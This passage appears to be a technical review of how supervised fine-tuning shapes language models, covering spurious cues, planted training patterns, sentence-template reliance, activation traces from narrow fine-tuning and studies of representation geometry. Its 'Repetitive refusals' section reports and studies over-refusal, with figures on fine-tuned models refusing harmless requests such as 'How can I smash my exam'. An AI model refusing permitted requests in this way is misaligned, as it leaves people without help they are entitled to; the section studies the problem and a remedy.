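K reflects how similar two examples are in the network's computation, which may differ from how similar they are in meaning. Ren and Sutherland illustrate this with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. Training it on an image of a 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4. In language models, they found that training on one ChatGPT response raised the probability of other ChatGPT responses because they shared its style, even when their meanings were unrelated.

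This suggests how training can strengthen a cue's influence relative to that of the real task. Hundreds of updates per epoch can push the model the same way because the messages behind them all contain "please", while whatever makes a single message an exception may get only one such push per epoch. However, the formula covers only one step at a time, and adding up many steps requires assuming that the relative influence of one example on the others stays fairly stable during training. Ren and Sutherland report checks of this assumption for both digits and language models.

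### Phrases from one answer in another

The formula also predicts that an answer to one training question will become more likely as an answer to another question. To test this, Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned small models (0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters) for several epochs on 5,000 examples from collections of chat responses. Every 25 updates, they measured the log-probability of various responses to 500 of the training prompts.

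| Response to a training prompt | Log-probability during training |
|---|---|
| Its own training response | Rises throughout |
| A rephrasing of that response | Rises slightly, then falls |
| A response to a question outside the training set | Rises slightly, then falls |
| The training response to a different question | Rises throughout, but more slowly |
| The words of its own response in random order | Falls throughout |

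Probabilities must add up to 1, so raising the probability of the training response pushes down the probabilities of all other responses. Early in training, K offsets this for responses that resemble the training response, which include most ordinary English text. As the model fits its examples, G shrinks and the offset from K fades, so the probabilities of unseen responses start to fall. The probability of the training answer to another question keeps rising because the model also trains on that answer with its own question.

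Ren and Sutherland suggest that this explains some of the false statements models make after fine-tuning. A model might answer one question with a phrase or fact from its training answer to another. They measured the probabilities of complete responses rather than examining text the model wrote, so their results show the direction of this effect but not how often a user would notice it. Even the correct training response had a log-probability of only about −90 nats after eight epochs, so the model would almost never reproduce a whole answer word for word, but it is much more plausible that it would borrow a phrase.

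This experiment measured the effect of training length directly. Over the later epochs, answers from the training set kept becoming more probable as responses to the wrong prompts, while comparable answers from outside the training set lost their earlier gains. Every epoch used the same 5,000 examples, so we can't tell whether the same number of updates on new examples would have caused as much leakage.

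### Cues planted in the training data

Researchers can plant a pattern in training data and vary how often it appears. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) planted nine patterns in data for answering questions about documents, solving grade-school mathematics problems and following instructions with constraints. Each pattern affected either 10 or 90 percent of the examples. In one pattern, the correct answers about documents always contained a needless date. In another, the correct response was always "no answer".

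They fine-tuned three Llama 3 models, with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using SFT and two other methods. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of better and worse responses, and KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization) trains on responses labelled good or bad. In total, they produced 162 fine-tuned models. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three model sizes as the share of affected examples rises from 10 to 90 percent.

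| Task and planted pattern | SFT (%) | DPO (%) | KTO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents: needless keyword | 46.6 → 46.9 | 30.5 → 30.7 | 31.1 → 30.6 |
| Documents: needless date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Documents: answer late in the passage | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
| Documents: always "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |
| Mathematics: needless keyword | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
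| Mathematics: answers from 1 to 5 only | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Instructions: three-word vocabulary | 38.5 → 32.9 | 40.1 → 37.1 | 38.4 → 39.9 |

On the other two instruction tasks, SFT scored zero at both levels, so there was nothing left to lose.

The needless dates and keywords had almost no effect on accuracy, but the models may still have learned to add them, because an answer with a needless date can still be right. Counting needless dates in the models' answers would be a better test of whether they learned this pattern.

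Accuracy fell most when the pattern ruled out the correct answer. A model that has learned to reply "no answer" can't also name the person the question asks about. The largest model's accuracy fell furthest here under SFT, from 47.2 to 7.0 percent.

The way the data was constructed may explain the surprising rise in mathematics from 53.8 to 64.3 percent. Shuieh and colleagues added an instruction to some problems, such as dividing the result by 20, so that the answers fell between 1 and 5. The model still had to solve the original problem and then do one more calculation. It could gain little by guessing a small number, because the training responses included all the working.

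Shuieh and colleagues conclude that SFT holds up better on documents and the other two methods hold up better on mathematics. This conclusion reflects how accurate each method was, not how much the cue changed its accuracy. SFT's mathematics scores were already low at 10 percent and didn't fall at 90 percent, so the planted patterns probably didn't cause the low scores. The methods also differ in more than their loss functions, because the SFT runs lasted three epochs, while the others lasted one and used lower learning rates.

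Training length stayed fixed within each method, so we can only infer any effect of longer training. In the "no answer" data, extra epochs would probably help the model memorize the remaining 10 percent of examples without making it more likely to answer new questions.

### Sentence form as a sign of the subject

A model can also learn to use the grammar of a prompt as a cue. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studies syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech such as adverb, verb, noun. If nearly all the geography questions in a training set follow one template, a model may treat that template as a sign that the answer is a place.

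One study built 21,606 training examples from facts in Wikipedia, using a different template for each kind of fact. For example, every example about a country stated that a subject "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" the country. Examples about genres used an equally vague sentence with a different structure. The study fine-tuned OLMo 2 models of three sizes on these examples and tested them with altered prompts. Some prompts replaced words with synonyms or antonyms, some replaced them with random words of the same part of speech, and some were paraphrases with a new structure. Each test used either the fact's own template or one from another subject area.

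| Model (instruction-tuned) | Template | Exact wording (%) | Synonyms (%) | Antonyms (%) | Random words (%) | Paraphrase (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Own | 93 | 91 | 90 | 24 | 53 |
| 1B | Other | 42 | 40 | 41 | 25 | 44 |
| 7B | Own | 92 | 91 | 90 | 22 | 75 |
| 7B | Other | 51 | 43 | 49 | 27 | 63 |
| 13B | Own | 94 | 93 | 93 | 13 | 84 |
| 13B | Other | 40 | 42 | 56 | 24 | 50 |

The template from another subject area lowered accuracy on the exact wording by 41 to 54 points. Antonyms made almost no difference when the prompt used the fact's own template, although they reversed the meaning of the sentence. The models had evidently learned to respond to the form of the prompt, and the meaning of some of its words had little effect.

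However, the models can't have used grammar alone, because their accuracy fell to between 13 and 24 percent when the prompts contained random words with the right parts of speech. The antonym prompts kept most of the training wording, so the models may have relied on familiar phrases as much as on grammatical structure.

The vague wording also makes the test harsher than it looks, and part of the drop may come from prompts that have no single right answer. If all a reader knows is that Paris has "an established relationship with" something, they can't tell whether the answer should be a country, a river or a dish. During training, the template was the best available sign of which kind of answer to give, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on it.

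Tests on ordinary tasks avoid this problem, and their results are mixed. Shaib and colleagues tested existing models on prompts from FlanV2, a large public collection of fine-tuning tasks. When they swapped in another task's template, with synonyms for some of the words, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy fell from 85 to 48 percent at judging the sentiment of tweets and from 61 to 46 percent at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On the second task, Meta's much larger Llama-4-Maverick fell only from 84 to 81 percent. Sentence form can also affect whether a model refuses a request.

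The main comparison varies model size and prompt wording, but not training length or the amount of data, so we can only infer what longer training would do. Because each kind of fact had a single template, the data contained no exceptions to the cue, and more epochs would have provided no training signal against using it.

### Prompts that never change

The same lack of exceptions may explain the failures that Chu and colleagues found after changing the rules of a card game and a navigation task. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue that SFT failed because every training prompt contained the same instructions. The model had to attend to the cards, which changed, but could ignore the sentence that gave the value of a king.

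Lin and colleagues tested this on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban training set had 3,981 positions, each with the correct move (up, down, left or right). The test prompts used different names for the moves, such as 1 for up and 2 for down. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 15 epochs and tracked the models' scores during training.

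Under the new instructions, success typically rose briefly and then collapsed to almost zero. Lin and colleagues also measured the share of answers that were valid, meaning moves listed in the prompt, whether or not they were good. This share started high and fell rapidly during fine-tuning, so the models could follow the new names at first but then lost that ability.

In a further test, the prompt still asked for the new names, but the scoring program accepted only the old ones, so a model that followed its instructions would fail. After training on fixed prompts, Qwen succeeded 93 percent of the time, which means it usually kept using the old names despite the prompt.

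To remedy this, Lin and colleagues varied the instructions. In each training example, they replaced the names of the moves with four random words and stated in the prompt what each word meant. They also tried training on worked reasoning instead of the move alone. The table shows success rates in Sokoban.

| Model | Training prompts | Training responses | Original names (%) | Letters (%) | Numbers (%) | Mixed symbols (%) | New names asked for, old names accepted (%) |
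|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Fixed | Move only | 98 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| Qwen | Varied | Move only | 91 | 92 | 89 | 84 | 0 |
| Qwen | Fixed | Reasoning | 100 | 73 | 80 | 22 | 3 |
| Qwen | Varied | Reasoning | 100 | 97 | 98 | 100 | 0 |
| Llama | Fixed | Move only | 92 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Llama | Varied | Move only | 91 | 89 | 91 | 85 | 0 |
| Llama | Fixed | Reasoning | 99 | 32 | 43 | 21 | 32 |
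| Llama | Varied | Reasoning | 99 | 95 | 95 | 99 | 0 |

Varied prompts raised success under unfamiliar names from zero to between 84 and 92 percent, even when the training responses contained no reasoning. This is strong evidence that the fixed instructions caused the failure. However, varied prompts lowered Qwen's success on a larger board with two boxes from 19 to 9 percent, although Llama's rose slightly.

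Varied prompts helped less in the card game. When all face cards counted as 5, they raised Llama's success from 0 to 64 percent, but under the changed rule that Chu and colleagues tested, success reached only 6 percent. Lin and colleagues say that varied prompts resolve the earlier failures, which overstates this result. Chu and colleagues' rule gives face cards values above 10, which never appeared in training, so the model faced unfamiliar arithmetic as well as a new rule. Training on worked reasoning raised success to 86 percent, and combining it with varied prompts gave 89 percent.

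These experiments used 15 epochs on a fixed amount of data. The curves show that the models lost their ability to follow new instructions as training on fixed prompts went on. For the table, however, Lin and colleagues chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests. The table therefore shows what varied prompts can achieve, but not whether the benefit lasts through all 15 epochs.

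Someone also has to notice what stays constant across the prompts before they can vary it. Renaming the moves breaks the link between a position and the word "up", but if the target were always on the right of the board, the model could still learn that pattern.

### A constant shift inside the model

Some features shared by all the training documents are hard to list in advance, such as a common topic like baking. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models fine-tuned on narrow material, including false facts about baking and risky financial advice. They found that this kind of shared feature affects how a model processes even unrelated text.

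Researchers ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through each model before and after fine-tuning and recorded the activations at a middle layer for the first five tokens. They subtracted one set of activations from the other and averaged the differences over all the texts, which gave one vector for each token position. If fine-tuning on text about baking changed only how a model processes such text, these vectors should be close to zero and reveal nothing about the training data.

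The vector revealed the topic of the fine-tuning. Minder and colleagues inserted the vector into the model while it processed a prompt that asked it to repeat a word, and recorded which tokens the model then predicted. Depending on the model, 20 to 80 percent of the top tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning data. For one model fine-tuned on baking, the most likely token was "Culinary". Adding the vector to the activations while the model wrote a response also revealed the topic. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the baking model began to write about a cake-baking method.

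Minder and colleagues tested how informative these traces are by giving them to GPT-5 and asking it to work out what each model had trained on. GPT-5 identified the general topic for 91 percent of the models when it had the traces and could ask each model five questions, compared with 39 percent when it had no traces but could ask 50 questions.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the shift is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about baking, a model can lower its loss by making baking-related text more likely regardless of the input. To test this, they removed the shift and measured the change in loss. At each token, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations along the shift vector with the original model's value and left the rest unchanged.

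Removing the shift raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested. On unrelated text, it lowered the loss for Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, as the overfitting account predicts. For Gemma 3, it raised the loss slightly, but so did replacing activations along other directions. Fine-tuning had apparently changed that model so much that restoring any part of its old activations disrupted it. The evidence that the shift harms performance on unrelated text therefore comes from two models.

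Mixing in unrelated data reduced the shift. Minder and colleagues kept the number of documents containing false facts at 40,000 and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. Even 4,000 web texts made the traces much weaker, and with 40,000, GPT-5 could no longer reliably identify the topic. Because the amount of narrow material stayed the same, the improvement came from the added texts. A bias towards baking no longer helps the model predict its training text when some of that text is about other things.

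In Llama 3.2, adding 4,000 web texts removed the traces almost completely, but the model also learned less of the false information it was being taught. This trade-off was milder in the other two models.

Training on fewer narrow documents also weakened the shift, but the model again learned the false facts less well. More unique examples can therefore strengthen an accidental pattern if they all share it. In the refund example, by contrast, new data helped because it kept supplying exceptions. These experiments varied the amount of data, so the effect of repeating the same documents for more epochs is inferred. Since the shift lowers the training loss on every document, further passes would probably preserve or enlarge it.

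### Repetitive refusals

Safety training often pairs many different harmful requests with nearly identical refusals. A model may then refuse harmless requests that only sound like harmful ones, such as "How can I smash my exam next week?" The decomposition above suggests that this happens because training on each refusal makes an opening such as "I'm sorry" more likely after any prompt that the network processes in a similar way. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* applies the same formula to such refusals, but only to the first token of the response, to keep the calculation manageable.

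*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured how repetitive these responses are. In general instruction data, 20.5 percent of two-word sequences were distinct. The paper reports 4.8 percent for safety data, but that figure comes from the most repetitive of its three safety datasets. The other two had 10.3 and 15.2 percent, so the safety data is more repetitive than the general data, but by less than the 4.8 percent figure suggests.

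They then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety examples and counted how often each resulting model refused harmless requests. They also measured the main directions of variation in each model's activations and compared them with those of the model trained without safety data. An alignment of 1 means the direction they tracked had not changed.

| Safety examples in the data (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Alignment of activations |
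|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 74 | 0.94 |
| 20 | 79 | 0.91 |
| 40 | 84 | 0.85 |
| 60 | 82 | 0.84 |
| 80 | 85 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 97 | 0.75 |

False refusals rose by 21 percentage points as the share of safety data went from 0 to 40 percent. But even with no safety data, the model refused 63 percent of harmless requests, which repetitive refusals in the fine-tuning set can't explain. Perhaps the scoring counted other unhelpful responses from this very small model as refusals. The mixtures also had a fixed size, so each added safety example replaced a general one. Some of the rise may come from having fewer examples of helpful answers.

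The link to activations is weaker still, because alignment and the refusal rate both change with the share of safety data. As that share rose from 40 to 80 percent, alignment fell from 0.85 to 0.77 while the refusal rate hardly changed.

Liu and colleagues varied the mix of training data but kept training length fixed, so their results don't show whether more epochs cause more false refusals. Repeating near-identical refusals would probably increase the model's confidence in them, but a second epoch also repeats the helpful answers.

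To reduce false refusals, they added a term to the loss that acts on the activations in the middle layers. In a separate comparison, it raised the score for handling harmless requests from 51 to 86 percent without lowering scores on general knowledge or on refusing harmful requests. They attribute false refusals to activations that vary along too few directions and say the new term penalizes this, but the formula as written rewards it. The term may well work, but its success doesn't confirm their explanation of false refusals.

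## How do internal representations change during fine-tuning?

As the previous section described, fine-tuning on narrow material leaves a constant shift in a model's activations. Studies of ordinary fine-tuning seem to disagree about how activations change. Some find that representations hardly change, while others find large changes. They also differ on whether fine-tuning spreads representations over more directions or squeezes them into fewer. Much of the disagreement arises because the studies use measures that compute different things.

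### Comparing a model before and after training

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of matching entries, and |a| is the length of a. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Researchers usually run the same text through the original and the fine-tuned model, compare the two activations for each token, and average the results.

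Two vectors that share a large component can have a high cosine similarity even if their other components differ greatly. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, although their second entries have opposite signs. Language model activations often share large components like this, so a similarity near 1 is weaker evidence of stability than it seems. If two vectors have equal length, a similarity of 0.96 means that the difference between them is 28 percent as long as either one. Cosine similarity also ignores changes in length.

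Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two models arrange a set of texts relative to one another. For each model, researchers compute the product a · b for every pair of texts, which gives a square table K with one row and one column per text. They center the table, which is equivalent to subtracting the average representation first, and then calculate what amounts to a cosine similarity between the two tables:

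CKA = tr(K_base K_SFT) ÷ √(tr(K_base²) × tr(K_SFT²))

where tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries.

CKA would stay at 1 if fine-tuning rotated every representation in the same way, even if the cosine similarities fell to zero. It would also stay at 1 if fine-tuning added the same vector to every representation, so it can't detect a constant shift like the one that narrow fine-tuning produces.

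### Counting the directions in use

Effective rank describes a single model. Researchers collect representations of many texts, subtract the average, and find the perpendicular directions along which the representations vary. Each direction has an eigenvalue, which is the variance along it. If p_i is the share of the total variance along direction i, then

effective rank = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

The sum, including its minus sign, is the entropy of the shares. Four directions with equal shares of 0.25 have an entropy of ln 4, so the effective rank is 4. If one direction dominates, with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, the entropy is 0.59 and the effective rank is about 1.8, even though all four directions are still in use.

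Effective rank depends only on how evenly the variance is spread across directions, so two models with completely different representations can have the same effective rank. A direction with a tiny share of the variance barely affects the effective rank, even if the model depends on that direction for some task.

Intrinsic dimension is the number of independent ways in which the representations vary locally. The TwoNN method estimates it from the distances between each point and its two nearest neighbours, r₁ and r₂. If F(μ) is the share of points for which r₂ ÷ r₁ is at most μ, then

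d = −ln(1 − F(μ)) ÷ ln μ

For points scattered along a line, half the ratios are below 2, so the estimate is ln 2 ÷ ln 2, or one dimension. In 20 dimensions, a point's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far from it, so half the ratios are below about 1.035.

The effective rank and intrinsic dimension of the same data can differ greatly. Suppose 90 percent of the variance lies along one direction and the rest is spread evenly over 19 others. The effective rank is 1.9, but with enough points the intrinsic dimension would be close to 20. Small random variation can therefore raise the intrinsic dimension while hardly affecting the effective rank.

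### Breaking activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to something recognizable, such as code syntax or apologies. In the version that Google released for its Gemma 3 models, the feature strengths z and the reconstructed activation ĥ are

z = JumpReLU((h − b_dec) W_enc + b_enc)
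ĥ = z W_dec + b_dec

where h is the original activation, the W matrices and b vectors are learned, and JumpReLU sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features.

*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* used these autoencoders to track how fine-tuning changed Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model with 26 layers. The study fine-tuned a separate copy on each of three sets of 2,000 examples: GSM8K math problems, refusals of harmful requests, and MultiNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. After every 400 examples, it compared the copy's activations on 100 held-out texts with the original model's, both directly and after the autoencoders converted them into the strengths of 262,144 features. The table shows the cosine similarities for MultiNLI.

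| Training examples seen | Layer 7, raw | Layer 7, features | Layer 22, raw | Layer 22, features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.997 | 0.909 | 0.971 | 0.740 |
| 800 | 0.997 | 0.900 | 0.966 | 0.678 |
| 1,200 | 0.996 | 0.893 | 0.963 | 0.637 |
| 1,600 | 0.996 | 0.883 | 0.962 | 0.602 |
| 2,000 | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |

At layer 22, the similarity of the raw activations never fell below 0.96, while the similarity of the features fell to 0.557 and was still falling when training ended. The paper's introduction gives 0.509 for the final value without explaining the difference. In the other two copies, feature similarity ended at about 0.71 and raw activation similarity at 0.97 and 0.98.

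The contrast between the raw activations and the autoencoder features is smaller than it looks. The autoencoder subtracts the constant vector b_dec before it computes the features, which removes some of the shared component that keeps the raw similarity high. Its threshold also magnifies small changes, because a feature that falls just below it is set to zero. The raw activations also kept changing. If their lengths stayed about the same, the distance between the old and new activations at layer 22 grew by about 17 percent between the 400th and the 2,000th example. The distance between the feature vectors grew by about 31 percent.

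It is less clear how much of this change was meaningful. The dictionary came from the original model and stayed fixed, so it may describe the new activations less well. The study didn't add random noise of the same size to the activations for comparison or test the fine-tuned models' behaviour. It also used each example only once, so it can't separate the effects of repetition from other effects of longer training.

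Some of the study's claims about particular features rest on very small counts. Its method selects the ten most affected features for each unusual direction of change. The study reports that safety training is unusual because it changed 30 features at layer 7 and only 10 at layer 22, but these totals mean only that the method found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Features related to code made up 40 percent of those changed at layer 22 by MultiNLI training, but that was four features out of ten.

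There is better evidence that the changes are more varied in later layers. A single direction accounted for 68 to 89 percent of the variation in how activations changed at layer 7, depending on the task, but the leading direction at layer 22 accounted for only 17 to 33 percent. Fine-tuning seems to change early layers in much the same way for every token, while its effect on late layers depends more on the text.

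### The last layers change most

Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a similar difference between early and late layers in larger models. They compared the released base and fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B and of four OLMo 2 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They chose these families because the developers had published versions trained with SFT but without later preference training.

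In OLMo2-32B, CKA stayed above 0.98 up to layer 56 and then fell to about 0.94 at the last layer. The distance between the two models' average representations was below 1 in most layers but over 12 at the end of the network. That distance probably exaggerates the difference between layers, because activations are much larger in the last layers. CKA isn't affected by the overall size of activations, so its decline is better evidence that the late layers changed more.

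Effective rank hardly differed between the base and fine-tuned models. In both, it was fairly high in the middle layers and low in roughly the last fifth of the network, so fine-tuning didn't cause the drop. Zhao and colleagues call this drop a collapse, but they are comparing early and late layers of the same model.

The weights also change most near the output. In a separate fine-tuning run on OLMo2-13B, Zhao and colleagues measured a change of about 0.05 in the early layers and over 0.10 in the last layer. They suggest this is because the training signal weakens as it passes back from the output through the network.

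The layers that change most during fine-tuning may not be the ones that matter most for performance. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from 12 base models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters, using datasets that covered general instructions, code, mathematics and older language tasks. For each layer, they measured how far the weights moved and how strongly that movement correlated with the gain in benchmark accuracy. The weights moved most near the output, but the correlation was strongest about 60 percent of the way through the network.

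Intrinsic dimension also began to rise at about this depth. Harada and colleagues calculated it for representations of the training data before and after fine-tuning. The values were nearly the same in the lower half of the network, but from 60 percent depth to the output, they were higher in the fine-tuned model. They conclude that updates to the middle layers "actively expand" the space the model uses. But their evidence is a correlation. Some datasets may both suit a model and change its middle layers, without that change causing the good fit.

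### What happens over fifteen epochs

Most of these comparisons use the end of training or a single pass through the data. The most direct study of repetition is *A Comparative Study of Learning Paradigms in Large Language Models* (Janapati and Ji, 2025), which followed representations through 15 epochs, or about 930 updates, on the same examples. Janapati and Ji fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-13B with LoRA on 1,000 examples from each of eight datasets, including MMLU and datasets for sentiment classification and judgements of grammar.

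The intrinsic dimension of the representations at every layer was estimated after each epoch from the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to answer. It sometimes fell early in training but then generally rose, and it changed most in the later layers. The averages across layers for training prompts and for 5,000 validation prompts often rose and fell together, so the increase wasn't limited to text the model had memorized.

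Janapati and Ji note that an earlier study had recommended using intrinsic dimension to choose a checkpoint, but in their own experiments a higher dimension didn't generally mean higher accuracy. For Llama-3-8B on MMLU, the dimension kept rising after validation accuracy had levelled off. On some other datasets, accuracy rose sharply while the dimension fell.

They also compared fine-tuning with in-context learning, in which the model sees worked examples in the prompt and its weights don't change. In-context learning produced representations with a higher dimension than fine-tuning did, but its answers were less accurate. A concurrent study by Doimo and colleagues found that fine-tuning produced the higher dimension, so the result may depend on the setup.

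Janapati and Ji did not train a model for the same number of updates on new examples, so we can't tell whether repeating examples caused the expansion or whether it would happen in any run of that length. The results also may not apply to long chain-of-thought data, because the answers in their tasks are only a word or a letter.

### Expansion under SFT and contraction under reinforcement learning

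*Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, by Li, Agrawal and colleagues, also reports an expansion, measured by effective rank. They ran 15,000 web texts through checkpoints of an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model, which the Allen Institute for AI built from Llama 3.1. For each text, they took the last layer's representation of the last token.

Effective rank rose throughout SFT, rose further during preference training with DPO, and fell throughout the final stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers. The SFT result comes from a series of checkpoints, so it shows a steady trend, not just a difference between start and finish.

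Li and colleagues suggest that the expansion in effective rank helps a model memorize individual instructions but makes it less robust on unfamiliar data. To test this, they fine-tuned checkpoints from different points in the pretraining of OLMo2-1B. Checkpoints with more pretraining ended with a lower loss on data like the fine-tuning set and a higher loss on a different set of instructions. But every SFT run lasted two epochs, so the experiment tested the effect of longer pretraining (discussed in a later section). It doesn't show that longer SFT reduces robustness by raising effective rank.

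A larger effective rank also doesn't mean more varied answers. A link between the two would fit the reinforcement learning results, where the model's effective rank fell and it solved fewer problems when it had 256 attempts at each one. But ordinary SFT raised effective rank here, while it reduced the variety of answers in Ruan and colleagues' experiments. The models and data were different, so the results don't directly contradict each other, but they are a reason not to treat effective rank as a measure of output variety.

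### A report of collapse

In *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that successive stages of fine-tuning make representations narrower and the model harder to train further. They used LoRA to train Qwen2.5-1.5B first on general instructions and then on mathematics, code and refusals. After each stage, they measured activations on the same 12,000 texts, which contain both prompts and responses. They also trained each checkpoint briefly on a new task to see how well it could still learn.

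| Checkpoint | Effective rank (share of maximum) | Average similarity between activations | Score after brief training on a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.74 | 0.08 | 71.0 |
| General instructions | 0.71 | 0.10 | 69.4 |
| Mathematics | 0.66 | 0.13 | 66.8 |
| Code | 0.63 | 0.15 | 64.9 |
| Refusals | 0.58 | 0.19 | 60.7 |

Effective rank and the score on the new task both fell with every stage. The similarity column shows the average cosine similarity between pairs of activations, so a rise means that the activations point in more similar directions on average.

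Liu and colleagues combine several such measurements into a collapse index. It averages five quantities:

- the loss of effective rank
- the loss of participation ratio, a related measure that gives more weight to the largest directions
- the rise in similarity between activations
- the rise in the share of variance along the largest directions
- the overlap between the LoRA updates of different stages

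Before averaging, they standardize each quantity within a model family, so that it is expressed in standard deviations from that family's mean.

This makes the index a poor basis for comparing model families. Standardizing removes differences between the families' average levels, yet the paper lists higher values for TinyLlama than for Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 as if they were comparable. The index can also rise without any further change in the activations, because its fifth quantity describes weight updates. The separate measurements are more informative, and Liu and colleagues advise checking them too.

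There are several reasons to be cautious about these results. The paper describes its training data only by type, and its text and tables don't always agree. For example, the text says that the score on the task being trained rose at every stage, but a table shows a drop from 67.5 to 66.9 after training on code. The starting effective rank of 0.74 is also surprisingly high. In a model whose activations have 1,536 entries, it corresponds to more than 1,100 directions, although language-model activations usually vary mainly along far fewer.

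Even if the measurements are right, they don't isolate the effect of longer training, because each stage introduced a new kind of data as well as more updates. An appendix graph shows collapse growing with the number of tokens in a stage, which is more relevant to training length, but the paper gives no exact values.

### Can representations expand and collapse at the same time?

The studies that measured how many directions or dimensions a model uses differ in almost every other respect:

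| Study | Measure | Tokens and layers | Training compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Effective rank | Last token of web texts, last layer | Checkpoints during SFT | Rises |
| Janapati and Ji | Intrinsic dimension | Last token of task prompts, all layers | 15 epochs | Sometimes dips, then generally rises |
| Harada and colleagues | Intrinsic dimension | Whole training texts, all layers | Before and after SFT | Rises in later layers |
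| Zhao and colleagues | Effective rank | Average over each text's tokens, all layers | Before and after SFT | Hardly changes |
| Liu and colleagues | Effective rank | All tokens of prompts and responses, strongest in middle and late layers | Four successive SFT stages | Falls |

Token position could explain much of the conflict. In a 500-token text, the last token provides only 0.2 percent of the activations in an all-token measurement, so its representations could spread out considerably with little effect on that measurement, while those of the other 499 tokens became more alike. Both changes are plausible during SFT. A model that has learned a task may separate prompts more clearly at the point where it has to answer. Similar training responses may also make the activations within its answers more alike, especially when many of those responses are refusals.

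Averaging over a text's tokens can hide either change. If fine-tuning moves some tokens' activations one way and others the opposite way, the average may not change. Zhao and colleagues also don't subtract the mean when they calculate effective rank, so the average activation counts as one very large direction and makes the result less sensitive to changes in the other directions.

The results also depend on which layer is measured. Intrinsic dimension increases most clearly in the later layers, and the effective rank of last-token representations increases at the very end of the network, so a measurement at an early layer would probably show little change. The two measures could also move in opposite directions for the same tokens at the same layer, because intrinsic dimension is local while effective rank depends on the overall spread of the representations.

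The number of training stages is a weaker explanation. Effective rank fell slightly during Liu and colleagues' first stage, which was ordinary instruction training, but rose during SFT in the Tülu model. Differences in the models, the texts or the reliability of the measurements must explain at least part of the gap.

None of the six studies calculated effective rank for both last tokens and all tokens of the same model, so the token-position explanation remains untested. The evidence for expansion is currently stronger, because three research groups found it in late layers using different models and two measures, while the evidence for collapse comes from one thinly documented paper.

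### Do longer runs end up in the same place?

Harada and colleagues fine-tuned three models (a Qwen, an OLMo and the Japanese LLM-jp) on different datasets, saved checkpoints after each of ten epochs, and placed them on a two-dimensional map. As training continued, checkpoints from different datasets moved towards a shared region, though one might have expected them to move further apart.

The map shows the models' outputs, although Harada and colleagues sometimes describe it as showing representations. For each model, they recorded the log-probabilities it assigned to text from 1,950 benchmark questions, then used t-SNE, a method for plotting high-dimensional data, to reduce those 1,950 numbers to two. Two models can assign similar probabilities while computing them differently, so the convergence doesn't show that their activations became more alike.

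Distances on a t-SNE map are also unreliable, because the method is designed to keep near neighbours together but can stretch or shrink the gaps between groups. The movement towards a shared region suggests that later checkpoints had more similar neighbours, but it doesn't show how similar they became. Comparing the original 1,950 numbers directly would show this.

One plausible reason for the convergence is a shared style of answering, since all the datasets teach a model to respond to an instruction, whatever their subject. But the map grouped checkpoints almost perfectly by base model, which suggests that the base model still mattered far more than the dataset. The convergence is therefore mostly between versions of the same model.

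Training on more examples moved the models only slightly on this map. Models trained on 20,000 examples tended to lie nearer the edge than those trained on 1,000, which lay nearer the centre. The larger sets didn't consistently improve accuracy. Harada and colleagues suggest that training on 20,000 examples can pull a model away from the best region, but being near the centre isn't in itself a sign of quality.

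This result concerns broad instruction data and benchmarks that mostly test existing abilities, so it doesn't conflict with the gains from extra examples in long chain-of-thought training. A map of final checkpoints might look quite different if the models were trained to write thousands of tokens of reasoning.

### Do changes in representations cause changes in behaviour?

A causal test alters a representation directly and then measures what the model does. In the clearest example, Minder and colleagues removed the constant shift from narrowly fine-tuned models, but they measured the effect on loss, not on the quality of answers.

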